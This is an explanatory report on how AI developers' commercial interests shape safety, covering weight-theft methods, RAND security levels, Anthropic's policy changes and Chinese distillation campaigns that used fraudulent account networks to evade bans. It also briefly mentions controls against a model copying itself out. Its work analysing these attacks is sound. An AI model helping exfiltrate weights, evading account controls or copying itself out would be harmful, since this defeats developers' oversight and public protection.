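# How frontier AI developers' commercial interest in protecting models and acquiring compute affects AI safety

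## What frontier developers own, what it costs and how rivals can take it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China not far behind. Training costs the leading companies billions of dollars, and a rival can reduce the return on that investment by stealing a model, imitating it, or buying more computing power and building a better one. Developers also decide how carefully to test and guard their models and when to release them, so their commercial interest affects AI safety. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Protecting the investment sometimes makes outsiders safer too, but it can also do little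 for them or harm them.

### The model file and the machines that run it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. The numbers start out random. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and the developer adjusts the numbers after each batch of predictions to make the next batch slightly better. Later rounds reward useful answers and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The result is a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

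The file is small for what it costs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has one trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model of that size would take up 2 terabytes. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold that much, and a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer it in about four and a half hours. Running the model takes more equipment. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 25 of them.

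Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity that training and inference need. Most customers never get a copy of the model file. They use a website or an app, or pay for an API, an interface through which their own software sends requests and receives answers. Many pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model processes or generates, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes.

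Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so it can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, permanently gives up that control because it cannot recall the copies. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private.

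### Weights, outputs and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that hackers, states and insiders might obtain information about its models, and that someone might take a job there under a false identity to do it. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has succeeded.

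A model's outputs are easier to get, because the developer sells them. In distillation, an engineer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model, the student, to answer in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when a company does it to someone else's model against the terms of use. The student gains part of the stronger model's ability without getting its weights. It is hard to measure from outside how much ability the student gains, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) concedes, although it argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies involved.

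Developers also own research methods, including knowledge of which data to use and in what proportions, how to reward a model during training, and which promising ideas failed. Researchers can remember much of this and take it with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. A rival that learns the methods still has to pay for its own training run, but it can skip many of the original developer's failed experiments.

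A rival that steals a model, by whatever method, still needs chips. Even with the weights of a leading model, it must pay for inference on every request it serves, and it needs more compute to train a successor. A developer can therefore lead by having a better model or by having more compute, and theft can end the first lead overnight without ending the second.

### A large bill first and a short time to earn it back

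A frontier model is expensive to create and costs almost nothing to copy. The cost of running it falls in between and grows with use. Anthropic's accounts, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, give an idea of the proportions. In the first half of that year, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The larger figure is the outlet's estimate, which subtracts the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost from the total compute bill of $8.95 billion. Neither figure is the price of a single model, since research spending also covers failed experiments and future models. The underlying figures are the company's own, and the cover of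 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US market regulator has not judged the document's accuracy.

A little arithmetic explains why time matters so much with costs like these. Suppose a model costs F to create, sells at a price p per unit of use, costs c per unit to run, and finds buyers for q units a week over T weeks. The developer recovers its money if

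(p − c) × q × T ≥ F.

If F is $1 billion, a developer that can sell for a year needs a margin of about $19 million a week to recover it. If it can sell for only seven weeks, it needs about $143 million a week. A competitor that has stolen the weights has almost no F to recover and makes money at any price above c, which pushes p down for everyone else.

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 AI models in turn held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for a median of about seven weeks each. The index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, standard tests of AI ability, into a single score. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had held the top score for 352 days before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024.

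The count makes the race look somewhat faster than it was. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it estimates that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads. It also counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI stayed on top for 194 days in a row. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, and that each new leader since has made a smaller jump, though the jumps come faster.

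A model can keep selling after it loses the top score, but not for long. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Competition from rivals is part of the reason, but Anthropic also replaces its own models quickly. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026.

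Open-weight models also limit how long a developer can sell a closed model, because once a free model is good enough, customers can run it instead of paying for a closed one. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took that day's best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

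Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Just Security cites a different comparison, in which Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months since 2023.

Developers face pressure on prices, though spending has so far not followed usage to open models. According to data from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited by Yeni Şafak, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, while Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem willing to pay for a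 leading model as long as it stays ahead, which gives its developer a strong reason to hurry. That reason is stronger because the developer must book much of its compute years ahead, before it knows what customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains.

### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice means the things a developer does, or allows others to do, to lower the chance that its models cause serious harm:

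- testing a model for dangerous abilities and for unwanted behaviour, before release and after it
- safeguards, meaning training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with serious harm
- monitoring what models and their users do, which can include reading the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer
- security, above all for the weights; the American think tank RAND grades it from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, enough against the most capable states
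- delay, when a developer puts off training or release until its protections are ready
- access for outside researchers, who can check the company's claims and find what its own staff missed

All of these take money, staff or time. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), citing the prospectus. A month is a long delay when the median time at the top is seven weeks, and a company that waits has no assurance that its rivals will too. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its precautions might slow its models' progress while rivals without such limits move faster.

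### When the company's interest and the public's part ways

A commercial interest can support a safety measure, support it only up to the point where it covers the company's own losses, or work against it. Which of these happens depends mostly on the size of the externality, the cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

In an invented example, a security measure lowers the chance of weight theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion in lost sales and everyone else $30 billion, for instance through cyberattacks. The measure saves the company $100 million on average, so a company that considers only its own losses will pay up to that amount. The average saving for everyone, including the company, is $400 million. If the measure costs $50 million, the company will buy it and the public will get the protection for free. The company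 has no commercial reason to buy it at $250 million, even though the total saving would exceed the price.

A business's interest in protecting its property can match the public's interest in safety, match it only in part, or conflict with it. A pharmacist who locks up morphine to avoid losing money on stolen stock also keeps the drug off the street. The owner of a fireworks factory has a financial reason to install sprinklers, which protect the building and the goods, but not to buy a wide strip of empty land around the factory, which would mainly protect the neighbours' houses. A perfume maker's interest in secrecy can harm customers, because US rules let cosmetics makers put the word "fragrance" on the label in place of the ingredients, which hides the recipe from competitors and also from customers with allergies who need to know what is in the bottle.

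Law and reputation can make the company bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on others. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause. The more likely such a suit is to succeed, the more of the $30 billion in the example the company should expect to bear. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. There is no formula for how much weight each should get, and under Delaware law, which governs the company, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty.

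A single measure can also both help and harm safety. When a developer requires API customers to prove their identity, it makes unauthorised distillation harder, which protects its sales, and makes it harder for criminals to use the model anonymously. But the requirement can also turn away independent researchers who want to test the model without the company knowing who they are.

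## Protecting model weights from theft

Developers have a stronger commercial reason to pay for weight security than for any other safety practice. It protects their sales and also keeps dangerous capabilities away from criminals and hostile states. But the losses a developer would itself suffer from theft may justify much less protection than the public needs.

### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leaks of model weights involved no break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model that Mistral had given the customer for early use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public study of the problem, cites both leaks in saying that models among the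 most capable of their time have leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice.

Employees can also take trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid notice. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. His method works for documents, but it would not work for two terabytes of model weights because a notes application cannot hold that much data.

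*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on what AI companies should do about security, describes several incidents at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither incident gave outsiders a copy of the model weights.

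The small number of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing a password or attacking software that the owner has not updated. Among the more exotic methods, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and a spy service can bribe an employee, plant a job candidate or pick up signals that leak from electronic equipment. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Another method is copying a model through its outputs, which needs different defences.

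The researchers sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. They then asked experts to estimate each class's chance of succeeding with each attack method in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore be vulnerable to those eight.

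Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encryption, tracking of every copy, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few central copies, copy-resistant software, approval by more than one person |
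| SL4 | Most operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, verified hardware, supervision of everyone with access |

At SL3, the company must assume that an attacker already has some access. It keeps the weights in a few monitored places, on machines used for nothing else. Researchers run experiments on the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and it builds two independent layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the weights.

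At SL4, a company cannot rely on software at the critical points, because state services may hold many zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Hardware has to enforce the limit on how fast data can leave. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read it. In mid-2024, RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not ready for production use. The company also needs four independent layers of defence and a security team that can overrule other departments.

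SL5 doubles the layers to eight. The company keeps the weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers, and lets nobody near the weights unsupervised. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The copies that serve customers are especially hard to secure because they must answer requests over the internet, and RAND called for more research on how to do that at SL5.

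The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced state operations. Some also insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

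### A standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the first draft of a technical standard for SL5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer that chose SL5 could switch to it within six months. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

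The design has two rings. The outer ring is a private network for research and training, with no connection to the internet. The inner ring consists of "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Each enclave's connection to the outer ring has a physical limit on bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass, so the weights should stay inside even if the other defences fail. Data too large for that connection has to travel on encrypted drives.

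This would disrupt how companies work. Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which must exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and they offer a daily exchange of drives as a speculative workaround. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Today's AI chips also fall short, because their makers don't guarantee security against physical attacks.

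The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get less of a model's value from customers and more from the research the model does in-house. It would therefore lose fewer sales by cutting the model off from the internet, and lose more if the model were stolen. These incentives may still come too late. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

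The same controls also hinder a model from copying itself out.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and a two-terabyte file

Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic applied it as a precaution. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed this protection, but could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons.

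The security half of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections aims to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, and against broad state campaigns that do not single it out. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. The goal is close to RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added more than 100 controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5 to 10 per cent its own standard had anticipated.

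One control is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password would still need the key and the second person's approval.

Another control, which Anthropic described as more unusual, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The size of the file helps the defender here. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying it takes

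t = 8S / r

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. Anthropic has not said what its limit is, so the rates below are illustrative. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the file from 16 bits per parameter to 4. That makes the stolen model somewhat worse but leaves it usable.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed file, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
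| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

Limiting how fast data can leave the network gives the security team more time to notice a theft, but a slow theft still succeeds if nobody notices it. Suppose the team has a 5 per cent chance each day of spotting the leak. At 10 megabits a second, a thief copying the full file has a 39 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. At 1 megabit a second, the chance is below one in 10,000, or about 9 per cent if the thief compresses the file.

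The company cannot set the limit on outgoing data close to zero, because it also has to send answers to customers. Suppose it sends a million tokens a second at about four bytes each. That takes 32 megabits a second, enough to carry the full weight file in under six days if a thief could use the whole connection. A thief who could hide the file in only 1 per cent of the traffic would need about 19 months. Some of RAND's experts called this kind of limit an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

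In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and said it expected them to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic also says outside auditors examined its initial design and suggested important improvements, but the published account of how well the controls work is the company's own.

### The insider exception and later versions of the policy

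Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it took effect, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's safety rules. Anthropic's (2026) change log confirms that this version took effect on 14 May 2025. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. The new wording also excludes every "sophisticated insider".

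A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require skill, so it could include an ordinary researcher with a grudge. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. How minor it was depends on how many employees can request such access, and the company's report on the standard doesn't include that number.

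RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, so the amended standard is weaker than SL3 on this point. The gap may be smaller in practice, since two-party authorisation is aimed at these employees. The exception also matters for outside attacks, because a criminal who takes over the laptop of an employee with access can do much of what that employee could do. A company that is not sure it can stop the employee can hardly be sure it can stop the criminal. The timing of the amendment suggests that Anthropic found the older wording hard to meet, though it does not prove that the company had been violating it.

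Anthropic changed its security commitments in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older policy required a matching level of protection for each level of dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide that protection in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. Its own security plans now appear in a published roadmap as goals that it will grade in public but does not treat as hard commitments.

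Anthropic explained the rewrite by citing RAND's finding that robust protection against the strongest states (SL5) was not yet possible and would need government help. This is a fair reason for Anthropic not to promise reaching SL5 on its own, but a weaker one for making the intermediate steps optional, since RAND did not conclude the same about SL4.

Versions 3.1 to 3.3, from April and May 2026, made smaller changes. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. By then Anthropic had also met one of its roadmap goals, to start ambitious research projects on stronger security. It is easier to assess whether a project has started than how much protection it produces.

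### OpenAI, Google and the levels companies have reached

Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies' public commitments showed no plan to secure their systems robustly. He examined Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's commitments for models that could help people cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2, which would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's policy, in his reading, committed it to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes.

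The documents he cites date from the first half of 2025, and Google DeepMind published a new version of its policy that September, so his criticism may be out of date. Both companies may also protect their weights better than they promise, and Google has decades of experience defending its systems against states.

Estimates of the security companies actually achieve are scarcer and older. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), Jeffrey Ladish put most leading AI companies somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, and had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. He called his estimate an informed guess and said the level probably varied quite a bit between companies. He also suspected that states had already stolen some weights or other crucial secrets, but he offered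 no specific case.

A lot has changed since then. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of the talk, and the ASL-3 controls came more than a year later. But in May 2025 the company still did not claim that it could withstand a state that targeted it. The SL5 Task Force also says that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5. The evidence suggests, roughly, that companies are working towards SL3 or somewhat beyond it, but no one outside the companies has measured how close each one is.

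### Why a company may stop too early

Suppose a developer has to choose a level of security for the coming year. As in the earlier example, a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. The numbers in the table are invented, and all except the percentages are in billions of dollars. The cost of security includes the sales the company loses because security slows its researchers. The last two columns add this cost to the average loss from theft, first for the company alone and then for everyone, including the company.

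| Level | Cost of security | Chance of theft | Total for the company | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0.1 | 30% | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| SL3 | 0.5 | 12% | **1.7** | 5.3 |
| SL4 | 1.5 | 5% | 2.0 | **3.5** |
| SL5 | 4.0 | 1% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The company does best at SL3, while SL4 is best for everyone together. Going from SL3 to SL4 costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 7 percentage points. That saves the company $700 million on average, too little to justify the price, but it saves everyone else another $2.1 billion. In general, if a step up costs ΔC and lowers the chance of theft by Δp, and a theft costs the company L and others E, the company takes the step when

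ΔC < Δp × L,

while the public interest favours it when

ΔC < Δp × (L + E).

The gap between the two rules widens as models become more dangerous. If a theft would cost others $100 billion instead of $30 billion, SL5 has the lowest total cost for everyone combined, at $5.1 billion compared with $7 billion for SL4. The company's own figures do not change, so it stays at SL3.

How much a theft costs the company also depends on the thief. A competitor that sells the stolen model takes customers from the company, but a spy service that keeps the model for its own hackers may take none, even though it is a greater danger to the public. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war. That sabotage would not hurt the company's profits until the war began.

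Companies feel only a fraction of the harm their security failures can cause, which is the first of his two reasons why market forces are not enough. The second is a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. Suppose, in the example, that $700 million of the $1 billion cost of moving to SL4 comes from customers who leave because the company's research has slowed while its rivals' has not. If every rival had to move to SL4 too, the company might lose only $200 million from customers leaving. The move would then cost it $500 million and save it $700 million, so it would be in the company's own financial interest.

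Ladish made a similar argument in 2024. He thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but almost certainly not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that he had no well-calibrated estimate. If SL5 costs much less than that, the gap between the security companies will pay for and the security the public needs is smaller.

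### Productivity, government help and legal duties

Stricter security reduces productivity, so a company that resists it isn't necessarily being careless with the public. A researcher who wants to change a model may have to wait for a colleague to check the code, and on an isolated network they can't look things up online or download a tool. RAND warns that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Even a company that wants the security can lose a lot of time to it, as Anthropic did when it delayed a major training run by more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft. Security also takes engineers' time away from other work, and some companies moved staff to it in 2026.

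Very strict security could also reduce safety if it slows a careful developer while a careless one keeps its pace. The careful developer's lead would shrink, leaving it less time to spend on safety. But a thief can eliminate the same lead overnight. The safety argument against strict security is therefore strongest for measures that slow researchers a lot and stop few thieves, and much weaker for measures such as two-party authorisation, which adds little time to each request.

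Analysts at RAND thought that software that makes model weights hard to copy would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, because many researchers could then use a model without being able to take it. Nevo wants the US government to help develop such tools now, even if companies don't install them immediately. He proposes that it fund secure chips, help screen staff and have its intelligence agencies test AI companies' security by attacking their systems four times a year. He also proposes that the government own highly secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

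Public money addresses the externality directly because the people who benefit from the extra security would help to pay for it. Governments can also test companies' security. Ladish points out that the best attackers work for states, so a company can't really know whether it would withstand them without such a test. But he notes that governments have a poor record of protecting their own secrets. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government and many of the plans for the F-35 fighter jet. He also worries about a government gaining exclusive control over a technology this powerful, and favours a partnership in which companies keep much of the technical work.

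The other way to narrow the gap is to make security a legal duty, which also weakens the race to the bottom because it binds competitors at the same time. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. It allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and put suitable protections in place. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since stealing them would add little danger.

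California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law does not prescribe a level of security, so a company can comply by following weak commitments, although the public can see what they are. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the cost of moving from SL3 to SL4 in the example.

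SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A policy proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June would count the theft itself. Such a rule would make it harder for a company to keep a theft secret, and the risk to its reputation would give it another commercial reason to prevent one.

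## The distillation campaigns against US models, 2024 to 2026

Securing a model's weights cannstop a rival from training on the model's answers. From early 2025, American developers, and later the US government, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, mostly through fake accounts and in violation of the terms of use.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

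A language model writes one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent, "Sydney" 8 per cent and everything else 2 per cent.

A developer that distils its own model can see all these probabilities and train the student to match them. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and here the loss is

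L_full = − Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x, y_<t) · log p_S(v | x, y_<t).

In this formula, x is the question, y_<t is the answer before step t, v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The loss is smallest when p_S equals p_T. The student learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a far more likely mistake than Paris.

A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, or at most the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens. The student then has to learn from the tokens y_t that the teacher happened to pick:

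L_text = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t).

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's answers in place of human writing. L_text averaged over many answers drawn from the teacher equals L_full, so the student has the same target but needs more data to reach it. Estimating the teacher's 90 per cent probability for Canberra from samples alone, with a typical error of one percentage point, would require asking the question about 900 times. Nobody repeats a single question that often, but the student needs many varied examples to make up for the missing probabilities.

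A student model learns more from text that includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the reasoning shows how to reach the answer. Distillers therefore want the reasoning most, and developers have begun to hide it.

An engineer can also use the teacher as a judge in reinforcement learning, which means training a model by trial and reward. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one, and training changes the student to maximise

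J = E[r_T(x, y)] − β · KL(p_S ‖ p_0),

where r_T is the teacher's score for an answer y that the student wrote, and E is the average over such answers. The second term measures how far the student has moved from p_0, its state before this round, and β sets the penalty for moving. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5, so training makes the first answer likelier and the last two less likely. A score takes only a few tokens, which makes judging cheap. The student also never copies the teacher's wording, so a resemblance in style would not give the method away.

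### From DeepSeek R1 to the first counts

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, which was very little by American standards. OpenAI said within days that it had seen signs of distillation, but published no evidence.

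In a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and of hiding where its requests came from. Google also reported a distillation attack that month that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request to Claude and its answer, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the company that had started the debate.

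The type of request matters as well as the number, and DeepSeek used its requests in the ways that help training most. In some, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a judge in reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

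Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers run large networks of accounts and mix the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

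### Cooperation between rivals

When one developer blocks a distiller, the distiller may switch to a competitor's model. The leading developers therefore all benefit from telling each other which accounts, payment cards and network addresses a distiller uses, even though they compete for customers. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry body they belong to.

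The companies shared less than they might have. Bloomberg reported that month that they were unsure how much US antitrust law allowed them to share, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security data, but expects cautious company lawyers to hold it back until regulators say it is allowed. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyberattacks, and the following year Congress wrote a protection for such sharing into law.

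The caution also benefits customers, because dominant sellers that can jointly decide whose account looks suspicious could also shut out an inconvenient researcher or a lawful competitor. A protection limited to technical signs of fraud would carry less of that risk than a general permission to cooperate.

In a White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. A day later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Both moves came shortly before President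 Trump's trip to Beijing in May, where he was expected to push for economic concessions (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

### The campaigns of spring and summer 2026

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since its first disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them. The values in the last column are calculated by division.

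| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the transcripts as training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about one request every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate no human user could sustain.

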